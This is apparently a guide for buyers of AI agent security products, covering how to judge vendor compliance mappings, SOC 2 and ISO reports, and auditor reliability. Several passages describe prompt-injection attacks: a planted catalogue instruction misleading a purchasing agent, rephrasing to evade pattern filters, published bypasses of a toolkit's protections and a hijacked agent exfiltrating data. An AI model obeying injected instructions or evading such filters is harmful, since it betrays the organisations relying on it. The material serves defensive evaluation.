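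Other rows cite work that Microsoft does on its own code. The evidence for managing vulnerabilities (7.1) and for secure development (16.1) includes Dependabot and CodeQL, which look for weaknesses in software. Microsoft's launch post lists both among the practices it uses to build the toolkit. These scans matter to the buyer because a carelessly built security product is itself a risk, but they don't scan the buyer's own software. Row 7.1 also lists a feed of known vulnerabilities in MCP servers, which does help the buyer directly. When a row lists several pieces of evidence, it helps to check whose systems each one protects.

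### Comparing the requirement's text with the feature

A vendor's table usually gives only a short title for each requirement, and reading the framework's full text often changes the rating. For example, the title of CIS Safeguard 3.6 is "encrypt data on end-user devices", and the full text gives BitLocker and FileVault as examples, which encrypt the disks of Windows and Mac computers. Microsoft rates the toolkit "Full" because it can encrypt messages between agents, but that doesn't protect the files on a stolen laptop. The feature belongs under 3.10, on encrypting data in transit, where Microsoft also credits it. The right rating for 3.6 is a gap, or "not applicable" if the agents never run on end-user devices.

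Safeguard 5.3 requires a company to delete or disable accounts after 45 days of inactivity, where its systems support this. Microsoft cites the toolkit's `suspend()` and `revoke()` functions, which disable an agent's identity. But something also has to detect that an agent has been idle for 45 days and call one of these functions, and the row doesn't identify anything that does this. A developer could probably add a scheduled job for it. A buyer can test whether idle identities are disabled by creating one for an agent, leaving it unused past the limit and checking whether it still works. Even if they are, the toolkit would handle only agents' identities, while the safeguard also covers employee and administrator accounts.

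For data retention (3.4), Microsoft cites a policy document and an audit log whose entries expire after a time the customer sets. CIS requires a company to keep data according to its own documented process, with both a minimum and a maximum period. "Partial" would be an accurate rating for this row. The expiry setting can enforce a maximum period for the toolkit's own log. The policy document may help a company that has none, but the company still has to adopt it and apply it to the rest of its data, most of which the toolkit never handles.

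Sometimes a row gives the wrong title for a safeguard. Microsoft describes safeguard 16.4 as "establish and maintain a secure coding standard" and rates it full because the toolkit's project uses automatic checks on code. CIS 16.4 actually requires an inventory of the third-party components used in a company's software, with the risks of each, and a check of the list at least monthly.

The AI RMF page has similar errors. NIST's slides describe GOVERN 4 as a commitment to "a culture that considers and communicates AI risk" and GOVERN 5 as processes for engaging with the people and organisations involved with an AI system. Microsoft calls GOVERN 4 "Organizational Practices with Third-Party Entities" and cites signed plugins and a gateway as evidence. It calls GOVERN 5 "Risk Management Processes Are Defined and Implemented" and cites a risk classifier. Both get full ratings against requirements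 that NIST didn't write. Much of the evidence for GOVERN 4 would fit GOVERN 6, which covers third-party software and data, but the evidence Microsoft cites for GOVERN 6 is its own mappings to seven other frameworks.

In other rows, the toolkit's features do the kind of thing the safeguard requires, but only for agents. Safeguard 2.5 requires technical controls, such as allowlisting, so that only authorised software can run or be accessed, and the toolkit can restrict agents to approved MCP servers. Safeguard 8.9 requires central collection of logs, and the toolkit can export its records to Splunk or Azure Monitor. Safeguard 5.2 requires unique passwords, and the toolkit instead gives each agent a cryptographic key, which serves the same purpose for agents at least as well. None of these features covers a whole company, so "Full" still overstates the coverage, but a buyer can keep these rows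 with the note "for agents only".

### Looking for evidence of effect

None of this shows that a feature works against an attacker. The evidence in the CIS table is names of modules, functions and documents. The AI RMF page has a stricter standard, since a full rating requires production-ready code with tests. Microsoft's launch post mentions more than 9,500 tests, but such tests mostly check that code does what its developers intended. The benchmark figures on the AI RMF page measure speed, such as the time the toolkit takes to evaluate a single rule (about 0.011 milliseconds). The page also lists a red-team dataset and a benchmark of 30 scenarios based on OWASP's risks, but gives no results for either.

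Microsoft's mapping to OWASP's agentic risks, *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, rates the toolkit's coverage of goal hijacking as full. The feature behind the rating compares incoming messages with a list of text patterns and blocks those that match. An attacker can rephrase an instruction until it matches no pattern. Microsoft's limitations page also states that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection, such as the planted catalogue instruction that misled the purchasing agent.

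The toolkit could still have limited the damage in that case, for example with a rule against large orders. That is a good reason to use it, and describing the toolkit as a way to limit damage is more accurate than describing its coverage as "Full".

Microsoft also rates its coverage of unexpected code execution (ASI05) as full. Its evidence is a tool that flags one unsafe way of loading data in an agent's source code, and coding rules against two risky functions. An agent with permission to run shell commands can execute unexpected code without using any of these three. Lakera, by contrast, tells customers to supply a sandbox for this risk.

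Whether a control runs also depends on how the customer sets it up. If a developer adds the toolkit but loads no policies, the toolkit allows every action, and the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode, which refuses any action the customer has not explicitly permitted. Many of the full ratings depend on rules the customer has to write, so a buyer should ask which rules each rating requires.

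Comparing a vendor's pages with one another is an easy way to find weak claims. Microsoft's launch post says the toolkit has approval workflows, and the AI RMF page cites the source file for them, but the OWASP page says the toolkit has no built-in approval workflow. The CIS page gives partial credit for generating a list of software components, which the OWASP page says the toolkit can't do. The OWASP page also rates the toolkit against eleven risks, with eight full and three partial ratings, although OWASP's list has only ten. One of the full ratings is for the extra risk, "Agent Untraceability", so the toolkit has full ratings for seven of the ten risks on OWASP's list.

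Some of these contradictions may come from rapid development, since different pages may describe different versions. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, describes the packages as public preview releases and notes that version 4.0.0 combined 45 Python packages into five. A buyer should ask which version a mapping describes and check the mapping against that version, since a rating for a feature that has moved or disappeared is useless. Rubinlake also reports that outside testers examined the toolkit's code and published 15 ways to bypass its protections, though it considers the architecture sound in theory. It advises buyers to assume that these bypasses apply to their own deployment until they have checked.

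### How other vendors word the claim

Vendors describe very similar features with different verbs. The differences are easiest to see in SOC 2 mappings, because several vendors of agent products have published them.

Roval's *SOC 2 for AI agents* uses the strongest wording. Roval sells a registry of agents and a monitor that records the prompts agents send to models. It says that the registry "satisfies" one criterion, that the monitor satisfies two others, and that its checks for changes in agents' behaviour satisfy a fourth. Speakeasy's *SOC 2 for agentic AI* lists 14 criteria with the capability that "implements" each. It has no column for what a capability leaves undone and gives no rating for the other 47 criteria.

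Aguardic's *SOC 2 Compliance for AI Systems. Continuous Evidence* rates six of eleven criteria as covered, two as partial and three as not covered. The rows add up to those totals. Each row also has a "What you handle" entry, and Aguardic states that no single tool covers every criterion.

Attestix's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* describes software that keeps signed records of what agents do. The document's main labels for the criteria are "evidence-substrate", where the product generates evidence an auditor can examine; "record-only", where it only signs what the customer asserts; and "out-of-scope". Attestix is unusually honest in using "record-only", because a signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the statement is true.

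| SOC 2 criterion | Roval | Speakeasy | Aguardic | Attestix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC6.2: authorise users before issuing credentials | not listed | implements | not covered | evidence-substrate |
| CC6.5: make data unreadable before giving up physical assets | not listed | implements | not listed | out-of-scope |
| CC7.1: detect risky configuration changes and new vulnerabilities | satisfies | implements | not covered | evidence-substrate |
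| CC8.1: authorise, test and approve changes | satisfies | implements | covered | evidence-substrate |
| C1.2: dispose of confidential information | satisfies | not listed | not covered | partial |

These are different products, so different ratings need not conflict, but the table can show a buyer which claims to check. C1.2 is a good example. The criterion, as Open Security Architecture quotes it, requires an organisation to dispose of confidential information in line with its objectives. Roval says its prompt monitor addresses this. But the monitor stores the full text of prompts, some of which will contain confidential information, so the customer has more to dispose of. Roval deletes these records after 90 days, but that removes only the copies it made. Aguardic's "not covered" is the sounder rating for a product of this type.

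The row for CC6.5 has a similar problem. The criterion concerns physical equipment, such as an old server that a company wants to discard. Speakeasy claims credit for revoking a retired agent's sessions and keys and deleting records on schedule, which are sensible measures but don't deal with physical equipment. Attestix leaves that equipment to the data centre's operator.

Roval relies on its audit trail for CC7.1. A log can show that a configuration changed, but it can't show that the new configuration is unsafe or that the software has a newly discovered vulnerability. Roval also places the vetting of model providers under CC6.6, whereas Speakeasy and Attestix both describe CC6.6 as protection against threats from outside the system and place suppliers under CC9.2. Readers can resolve this disagreement by checking the official text of the criteria.

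A vendor that words its claims carefully can still publish a careless table. Attestix counts 64 criteria when there are only 61, and several of its rows depend on features planned for a later version. Its table also uses a fourth label, "partial", that is missing from its totals. Aguardic marks CC8.1 as "covered", but the customer still has to decide who approves which changes and document it, so "covered" means only that the product helps.

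The verb still matters because it determines what a buyer can hold the vendor to. "Satisfies" means the product meets the whole criterion, so a single unmet part makes the claim false. "Implements" is nearly as strong. The Attestix labels mean only that the product generates certain records, which a buyer can confirm in a trial.

### The vendors' best reply

Microsoft could answer most of these criticisms by pointing to its disclaimers. It calls the mappings self-assessments and refers readers to their own auditors, so a careful reader should not conclude that anyone has certified the toolkit. Two other vendors, Aguardic and Prefactor, could respond similarly. Aguardic tells customers to validate its mapping with their auditor, and Prefactor says that making a customer compliant also takes legal, organisational and product decisions.

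The disclaimer is a good reply to the charge of posing as an independent auditor, because it shows that Microsoft made the ratings. But it doesn't make the rows more accurate. A reader still has to compare the row with the CIS text to find out that safeguard 3.6 is about laptops, and a mapping is meant to save that work.

Other publications also repeat a product's summary claims more than its disclaimers. Even Rubinlake, which praises the limitations page and recommends no more than a limited trial, turns Microsoft's claim to "address" all ten OWASP risks into "coverage of all 10". Enterprise DNA, which writes about AI for businesses, describes the toolkit as a standardised approach that teams can have "audited for compliance". The AI RMF page ends with a note that Microsoft prepared it for submission to NIST. NIST does not certify products against the framework, but a hurried reader could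 take the note as a sign of official review.

Microsoft's errors both overstate and understate the toolkit's coverage. Two of its summaries list fewer full ratings than the tables contain, and its OWASP page lists as absent some features credited to the toolkit on other pages. It is more likely that several people wrote these pages at different times and nobody reconciled them than that Microsoft deliberately inflated its ratings. The same problem is probably common among vendors that publish less, but their buyers have less chance to notice it.

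Buyers can ask for corrections to a mapping. Microsoft accepts them as public issues. With a commercial vendor, the buyer can send the row, the framework's full text and a proposed new rating, and ask for a written answer before signing. If the vendor changes "Full" to "Partial, for agents only", the row becomes more useful to the buyer.

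## Reading the SOC 2 report or ISO certificate behind a badge

Unlike a vendor's own mapping, a genuine SOC 2 or ISO 27001 badge is backed by an outside audit, but most of the evidence concerns how the vendor runs its own operations. The badge also doesn't show which systems the auditors examined, when they examined them, or what they found, which is what a buyer most needs to know.

For SOC 2, those details are in the report. There is no public registry of SOC 2 reports, as Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* notes, so the buyer has to ask the vendor for a copy and usually sign a confidentiality agreement first. Some vendors offer a SOC 3 report instead, a short public version without the individual tests and results. It can confirm that an examination took place, but it isn't detailed enough for most of the checks described here.

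### How a SOC 2 examination works

In a SOC 2 examination, the vendor's management describes the system it sells, chooses which of the five categories to include, and writes down the controls it relies on. It also signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. The accountant then gathers evidence and gives an opinion on the same points. A comparison of AICPA's examinations hosted by the US Department of Labor (2022) names the company's management as the "responsible party".

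Management can choose its own controls because the criteria mostly describe results. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) explain that an organisation addresses its own risks with suitably designed controls, and that applying the criteria takes judgment. CC6.2, for instance, requires a company to authorise people before giving them credentials. One vendor could pass by having a manager approve each request, and another by creating accounts automatically from its staff records.

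Under each criterion, AICPA lists "points of focus", features that a good control often has. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company's controls don't have to address every point. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion, and a small company may meet the governance criteria with a simpler structure. This flexibility is sensible because a ten-person start-up and a bank shouldn't need identical controls, but it also means that two companies with clean reports can have safeguards of very different strength.

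The accountant also judges the controls against the vendor's promises to customers, called service commitments. A vendor that promises to restore service within an hour needs better recovery arrangements than one that promises three days, though both may get a clean opinion. The report lists the main commitments, which a buyer can compare with the contract and sales pages.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. In a Type 2 report, the opinion also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, which Nexurion puts at three to twelve months.

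Suppose a vendor requires a second engineer to approve every code change. A Type 1 report dated 31 March supports the claim that the rule existed that day and would work if followed, but the engineers could have stopped following it the next day. For a Type 2 report covering April to September, the accountant would check changes made during those months. Neither type of report covers whether a control stops an attacker.

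### Where to look in the report

Most Type 2 reports have five parts, although the order varies and some reports leave out the last one.

| Part | Who writes it | What a buyer can find there |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The accountant | The result, the period, the categories and any qualification |
| Assertion | The vendor's management | The signed statement about the system and its controls |
| System description | The vendor's management | The product, its suppliers, the customer's duties and serious incidents |
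| Controls and tests | Management writes the controls, and the accountant adds the tests and results | How the accountant tested each control, and any exceptions |
| Other information | The vendor's management | Material that the accountant's opinion doesn't cover |

The last part can mislead a buyer looking for evidence behind a crosswalk. A vendor may place its mapping to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework there, in the same file as the accountant's signed opinion, but the mapping is still the vendor's unaudited work. Some accountants examine a second framework alongside the SOC 2 criteria, in a "SOC 2+" report, and the opinion then names that framework.

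The system description sets the boundary of the examination. A buyer should compare the system name with the product name on the order form, because a vendor with several products may have had only one examined. Recently acquired products and those still in beta are often outside the boundary.

Many agent security products come as both a hosted service and a package that customers run on their own machines. A report on the hosted service covers the vendor's servers and staff. It may also show how the vendor writes and releases code for the package, but customers have to secure the machines they run it on.

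Next, the buyer can check which categories the report includes besides security. Control Institute's *Availability Criteria (A1)* describes availability as including capacity and recovery after a disruption. Availability matters for a gateway that handles every tool call because, if the gateway goes down, the agents either stop working or, with a bad configuration, continue unchecked.

If the period a report covers ended ten months ago, the report gives no evidence about anything the vendor has released or changed since. Vendors often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed, but the accountant gives no opinion on that letter. A short period also limits the evidence, because a control that runs once a quarter may have run only once in a three-month report.

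The opinion can take four forms. In an unqualified, or clean, opinion, the accountant accepts the vendor's claims. In a qualified opinion, the accountant accepts them except for a stated problem, which readers can find fastest by searching for the words "except for". The accountant gives an adverse opinion when the problems are too serious and widespread for a qualified one, and a disclaimer when there wasn't enough evidence to give an opinion. A qualification about slow removal of former employees' accounts may matter much more for a product that stores customers' prompts than for one that keeps no customer data.

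A report can have a clean opinion even if some tests found problems. The accountant might find that the vendor took two weeks to close the accounts of two out of 25 former employees, record this as an exception, and still conclude that other controls met the criterion. Such exceptions are common and don't have to rule a vendor out. The buyer should ask what caused each one and whether the vendor has fixed it. Management's answers often appear in the unaudited last part of the report.

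#### How the accountant tested each control

Accountants mainly test a control by asking staff about it, watching someone carry it out, inspecting records, or performing it again themselves and comparing results. Asking is the weakest test and isn't enough on its own to show that a control operated effectively. If the test column beside an important control contains little except "inquired of management", the buyer should ask what else the accountant did.

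The accountant tests only a sample, so a clean result can miss violations. Suppose the accountant picks 25 code changes at random from several thousand and finds an approval for each. If engineers had skipped approval for one change in ten, a sample of 25 would include none of the unapproved changes about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07). If they had skipped it for one in twenty, that would happen about 28% of the time. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that engineers usually got approval, but only weak evidence that they always did.

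Some controls have no result because nothing triggered them. If the vendor had no security incidents during the period, the accountant can't test how well it responds to them and will normally note this in the report. A buyer who cares about incident response could ask for records of a practice exercise instead.

All these checks assume that the accountant did the work honestly and carefully, which is not true of every report.

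#### What the report leaves to customers and suppliers

The description lists controls that the vendor expects customers to run, known as complementary user entity controls. For a gateway, these might include writing the rules, routing every agent through it and restricting who can change its settings. The accountant doesn't check whether any customer does this. A hosted gateway that allows every action until someone loads rules, as Microsoft's toolkit does, could still get a clean report as long as the vendor lists the rules as the customer's job. A buyer should assign each of these controls to a named person before the product goes live.

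The vendor's own suppliers need the same attention. Many filters run on a cloud company's servers and send text to another company's model. The Department of Labor's comparison describes two ways for management to handle such suppliers. The inclusive method includes the supplier's relevant controls in the description and the tests. The carve-out method excludes them from both, and the report lists what the vendor assumes the supplier does.

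A criterion still applies when the vendor carves out the third party that does the work. According to Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023), under AICPA's updated guide, vendors shouldn't mark a criterion "not applicable" just because a third party does all the work. The vendor should describe how it meets the criterion through that third party. If a filter sends every prompt to an outside model, a buyer should expect the description to cover how the vendor chose and monitors the model's provider. The provider's own report may or may not cover the rest.

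### A prompt-injection filter with a clean report

A hypothetical vendor sells a hosted prompt-injection filter. Its SOC 2 Type 2 report covers security and confidentiality from January to June 2026, with an unqualified opinion and no exceptions. The vendor's website displays the badge under the words "proven protection for your agents".

| Control in the report | What the accountant checked | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
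|---|---|---|---|
| Managers approve staff access to live systems and review it every quarter | A sample of requests, and both quarterly reviews | The vendor limits who can read customers' prompts or alter the filter | Whether the filter recognises a malicious prompt |
| A second engineer approves each code change | A sample of changes | Unreviewed code rarely reaches customers | Whether a new version catches more attacks or fewer |
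| The vendor encrypts stored prompts | Database settings | Someone who steals a disk can't easily read the prompts | Whether a hijacked agent can send the same data out by email |
| Staff investigate alerts from the vendor's servers | A sample of alerts | The vendor usually follows up signs of trouble on its own systems | Whether anyone notices attacks that get past the filter |

The results in the third column are valuable because this filter reads everything that goes into its customers' agents, including confidential documents, so a careless vendor could leak a lot. An intruder who gained control of the filter could also turn it off for every customer at once. A buyer therefore has good reason to prefer a vendor with this report to an otherwise similar one without it.

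The SOC 2 report contains no evidence for "proven protection". Suppose one company's filter stops 95 of 100 attacks in a realistic test and a rival company's filter stops 20. If the two companies manage access and code changes equally well, both could get the same clean report, because the accountant doesn't have to test either filter against attacks.

Vendors sometimes answer that they also commission a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. The test is useful evidence, but it may have covered only the vendor's website and servers. The buyer should check whether the specialists also tried to get injected instructions past the filter.

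The vendor could do more within SOC 2 by promising customers a certain level of detection and adding the processing integrity category, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. It could then adopt a control that requires engineers to test each new version against, say, 2,000 known attacks and hold the release if the filter catches fewer than 95%. The accountant could inspect a sample of releases and confirm that the engineers ran the test and respected the threshold.

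A control like that would be much better evidence than anything in the table, because it would show that the vendor measures detection and acts on the results. Its value would still depend on the 2,000 attacks, since a filter could block old or easy ones every time and fail against someone who writes new ones. A buyer who finds such a control in a report should ask how the vendor chose the attacks and how often it replaces them.

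### What AICPA's 2026 proposals would change

The criteria behind current SOC 2 reports date from 2017. According to EY (2022), AICPA updated the points of focus in 2022 without changing the criteria. The consultancy Tevora (2026) found the same criteria still in force in August 2026 and advised companies not to make major changes based on speculation.

AICPA has since proposed a more thorough revision. It announced the draft on 28 October 2026, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service, and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft would combine overlapping criteria, remove some that companies no longer need and add requirements in areas that deserve more attention. New points of focus would cover:

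- AI governance and the monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation and data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from
- management of training data
- disclosure of outputs that AI generated
- risks from automated decisions

Any natural reading of "prompt manipulation" would include prompt injection, so the draft would name this risk in the SOC 2 criteria document. That should lead more accountants to ask about it. But Umesh describes the AI items as points of focus, and if AICPA keeps its current approach to points of focus, a company's controls won't have to address every one. The filter vendor could consider prompt manipulation, adopt a modest control against it and still get a clean opinion without anyone measuring how many attacks get through.

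If AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. A vendor that waits for the deadline and then has a twelve-month examination might not have a report under the new criteria until 2029. Until then, a buyer should check which edition of the criteria the opinion names.

The revision would also affect crosswalks. If AICPA merges or removes criteria, a vendor's row for CC6.2 or CC7.1 may refer to a criterion that has changed or no longer exists, and a coverage figure out of 61 will need a new denominator. Vendors would need to map their products again, and a vendor that only changes the criterion numbers will probably introduce errors.

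In November 2026, AICPA sought comment on a second draft that would update the criteria for describing a company's system (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). The existing criteria are DC section 200, a separate standard from the Trust Services Criteria (Cherry Bekaert, *AICPA Updates SOC 2 Guide and Issues Description Criteria*, 2019). They require management to describe the services it provides, its main commitments, the parts of the system, certain serious incidents, and the controls it leaves to customers and suppliers.

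A better description of an agent security product in its SOC report could help buyers as much as the new points of focus. KPMG lists management's description, risk assessment and AI governance among the places in a SOC report where a company's use of AI may matter. A buyer of the filter would want to know which model detects threats, who supplies it, how often it changes and what the product does when the model is unavailable. Buyers can ask for these details now, whatever the final criteria require.

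AICPA's Auditing Standards Board also proposed revisions to the attestation standards for accountants in February and March 2026, and asked for comments by 30 June (*Proposed attestation changes*, Journal of Accountancy, 2026). AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have a joint certification for AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

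### What an ISO certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is usually a page or two long, and it contains no test results. A certification body issues it after auditing the company's management system. Control Institute's *Audit Criteria* explains that the auditors compare that system with clauses 4 to 10 of the standard and with the Annex A controls that the company selected in its Statement of Applicability.

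Clauses 4 to 10 require every certified company to define the scope of its system, give people responsibility for security, assess and treat risks, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. The company has more freedom with the controls in Annex A. For example, a vendor whose staff all work from home might leave out some controls on securing offices.

The Statement of Applicability records those choices. It lists the controls the company considers necessary, the reasons for including them and whether each is implemented, along with the reasons for omitting any Annex A controls. A buyer should ask for it, though some vendors share only a summary. For an agent security product, good controls to check first are 8.25 (secure development), 8.29 (security testing) and 8.32 (change management). A software vendor should have a very good reason for excluding 8.25.

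The scope statement on the certificate shows which part of the company the audit covered. Suppose the filter vendor's certificate covers "customer support and corporate IT at the Leeds office", but the engineers who build the filter work in another city. The certificate is genuine, but it gives the buyer no evidence about how those engineers work. A scope such as "development, hosting and support of the prompt filter" would be much more relevant.

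Even with that wider scope, the certificate wouldn't be a product test. The auditors would review how the vendor identifies risks to the filter and might examine records of its security testing, but they wouldn't normally attack the filter or set a minimum detection rate. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, prohibits companies from using the certification mark in any way that suggests a product conforms. Speakeasy's claim that its own product meets the standards it helps customers enforce is therefore loosely worded at best.

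ISO certification works in a three-year cycle. Auditors first review the company's documents and readiness, then return to check that the system works in practice. If they find a major failure to meet the standard, the company has to correct it before it can get a certificate. For a minor failure, a credible plan to fix it is enough. In each of the next two years, auditors make at least one surveillance visit to check parts of the system. They do a fuller audit before renewal. The certificate doesn't list minor failures, so a buyer has to ask for the latest audit report to see them.

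ISO writes the standards but doesn't issue certificates. Certification bodies do, and national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, assess whether those certification bodies are competent. Accreditation is voluntary, so a company can buy a certificate from an unaccredited body. The product's buyer then has less reason to trust the audit, though it may still have been sound.

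A buyer can verify an ISO certificate in a few minutes. It should show the accreditation body's symbol, the certified company's legal name, the scope, the expiry date and the edition of the standard. The certification body can confirm that the certificate is still valid. A certificate against the 2013 edition of ISO 27001 is out of date, because the transition to the 2022 edition ended in October 2025.

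ISO/IEC 42001 certification follows the same cycle. The standard has its own Statement of Applicability and an annex of 38 controls, including one on verifying and validating AI systems. The company must also determine its role, such as developer or user of an AI system. A buyer should check which role the scope covers, because a certificate for the vendor's use of a customer support chatbot has little bearing on the vendor's filter.

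If the scope includes developing the filter, the certificate is more useful because it supports the claim that the vendor assesses the filter's effects on people and has a process for testing its model. A certification body accredited for ISO 27001 isn't automatically accredited for ISO 42001, so the buyer should check that its accreditation covers ISO 42001.

NIST does not certify anyone against the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), so a badge reading "NIST CSF certified" must come from a private scheme, a consultant or the vendor itself. An accountant can still use the framework in rigorous work, such as AICPA's separate examination of a company's whole cybersecurity programme, where management chooses the criteria for judging its controls. According to the Department of Labor's comparison, management is responsible in that examination for every control in the programme, including those that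 third parties run. A buyer who sees a CSF badge should ask who issued it and request the report, then check its scope, dates and test results as they would for a SOC 2 report.

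## Judging whether the auditor's work can be relied on

A SOC 2 report is useful evidence only if an independent accountant carried out the tests it describes. In March 2026, an anonymous author accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of supplying hundreds of customers with reports whose claims no accountant had properly tested. Delve denied it. Its customers included the maker of a popular AI gateway, so anyone buying an agent security product has reason to ask who did the testing behind the vendor's compliance badges.

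### What the leaked reports contain

Delve's software helps companies gather evidence for audits such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and separate audit firms then sign the results. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence, and that the audit firms signed them without checking. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve supplied invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The anonymous author worked for one of Delve's customers and investigated with people from others.

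Much of the case rests on a spreadsheet that Delve left public until late December 2025. The spreadsheet linked to draft reports, and DeepDelver's copy of those files includes 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2. Almost all of the 494 reports share the same text.

| Text in the drafts | Reports that contain it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about endpoint security in the system description | 493 of 494 | A template for describing common safeguards |
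| An ungrammatical sentence about security policies | 492 of 494 | The same template |
| A test result stating that the company had no security incidents | 259 of 259 Type 2 reports | Placeholder text for the auditor to replace |
| A test result stating that no customer had left | 259 of 259 | Placeholder text |
| A result about cyber incidents beside a control on buying insurance | 259 of 259 | Placeholder text with a mistake in it |

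The first two rows are weak evidence of fraud. Some compliance platforms help customers write the system description, as DeepDelver acknowledges, and many small companies use similar safeguards.

The other three matter more because the auditor is supposed to write the test results. They are also unlikely to all be true. If each company had only a 5% chance of losing a customer during its audit period, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be about two in a million (0.95²⁵⁹). A new start-up may have hardly any customers to lose, but even if each company's chance of losing one was 1%, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be only about 7%.

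To test whether the auditors later replaced the placeholders in Delve's drafts, DeepDelver compared one company's draft with its final report and found no difference except the audit firm's digital signature. DeepDelver says the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. If so, the audit firm signed the text that Delve wrote in advance, and Delve can't explain the placeholders by saying that these were only drafts. DeepDelver reports that Delve gave one customer a similar explanation.

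Outsiders can't check the claim about invented evidence as easily, since it depends on screenshots and DeepDelver's own account. According to DeepDelver, customers could click to accept ready-made board minutes, ten standard risks and three "security incidents" for a practice exercise. Delve allegedly recorded that some employees had finished their training and passed background checks when they had done nothing. DeepDelver also admits to knowingly adopting inaccurate policies and keeping quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to buyers' questionnaires. People seldom invent such admissions, but having made them gives DeepDelver a motive to blame Delve.

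### What Delve denied and what has happened since

Soon after the leak, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, had told customers in an email, which DeepDelver reprints, that the accusations then circulating were false and that there was "no impact to the validity of your audit report". He confirmed that a document with links to draft audit reports had been public, and blamed human error. The remaining dispute is about what the drafts show.

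After DeepDelver's article appeared on 19 March, Delve denied the accusations again. Infinity Compliance (2026) quotes its main defence: "We have never signed an audit report". Delve says that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final documents. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the accusation that Delve wrote what the auditors signed.

More allegations followed. According to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026), a Delve employee gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos on 28 March. Delve also lost the backing of the start-up investor Y Combinator. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes Delve's chief operating officer as writing that "YC and Delve have parted ways". The split is not a finding against Delve, because an investor can leave over bad publicity without deciding whether the accusations are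 true.

The lawsuit that some commentators connect with the Delve affair wouldn't by itself show how Delve prepared anyone's audit, even if it succeeded. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) calls Delve "fraudulent" in its subtitle and describes a class action that Lisa Gill filed on 1 April against Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers. But Gill claims that Mercor failed to maintain basic security protections of its own, and that is only an allegation until a court rules on it.

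In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki describes technology vendors "allegedly promising clean opinions" and drafting boilerplate reports, which an accountant then signs without doing an examination. She says such a report has no value, but that most companies hire credible firms and most firms use technology appropriately.

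Accountants had complained about template reports before DeepDelver published anything. In the February 2026 Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five reports from some providers are identical except for the customer's logo. O'Brien and the other accountants in the article work for competitors of the cheap firms, so they have an interest in saying this. Still, their account makes it more plausible that the problem extends beyond one company.

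A buyer given a report prepared through Delve can ask the vendor for a new examination without waiting for a verdict, because there are serious doubts that a new examination can resolve. Digital Today reports that Delve offered all its customers free re-audits. The vendor should choose the audit firm itself, since a re-audit by a firm that Delve chose would leave open whether the auditor's work can be relied on.

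### The malware in LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway that passes requests from software to AI models, and millions of developers use it. In March 2026, attackers got credential-stealing malware into it. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) reports that a user discovered the malware because a bug in it shut down his computer after he downloaded LiteLLM. The discovery probably came within hours. On 25 March, LiteLLM's website still displayed SOC 2 and ISO 27001 badges, which the company had obtained through Delve.

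Nothing published about the attack shows that a bad audit let the malware in. Apostol, in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*, reports that it arrived through a compromised dependency, which is outside code that a program relies on. A careful accountant could have checked whether LiteLLM had a process for vetting such code and whether its staff followed it during the audit period, but would not have inspected every later release for malware. A company can follow a sensible process and still let malware in when attackers compromise a supplier it has good reason to trust.

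A sound audit might still have helped. For example, if LiteLLM had weak controls on who could publish a release, an accountant might have noticed, and the company might have fixed them in time. Outsiders can't tell whether that would have happened, so the attack is poor evidence about the quality of Delve's work. A year without an incident at another Delve customer would also do little to show that its report was sound.

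The badges looked the same before the accusations, after them and during the attack, so a buyer could not tell from them that someone had challenged the audits or that the latest download was dangerous.

LiteLLM ended its relationship with Delve by 30 March. AllMind's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* reports that LiteLLM will use Vanta, a competing platform, and hire an independent auditor to verify its controls. A separate auditor is the right arrangement, but Delve's customers also had separate audit firms, at least on paper. The reliability of an audit depends on whether the auditor designs the tests, performs them and is free to report a bad result.

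### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even an honest auditor can feel pressure, because the company under examination chooses and pays the auditor and can hire someone else next year if it dislikes the result. A field experiment on pollution shows how serious the effects can be.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, each factory chose and paid a private auditor to report on its emissions. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true figures were typically higher. A reading slightly under the limit lets the client pass and looks more believable than one far below it.

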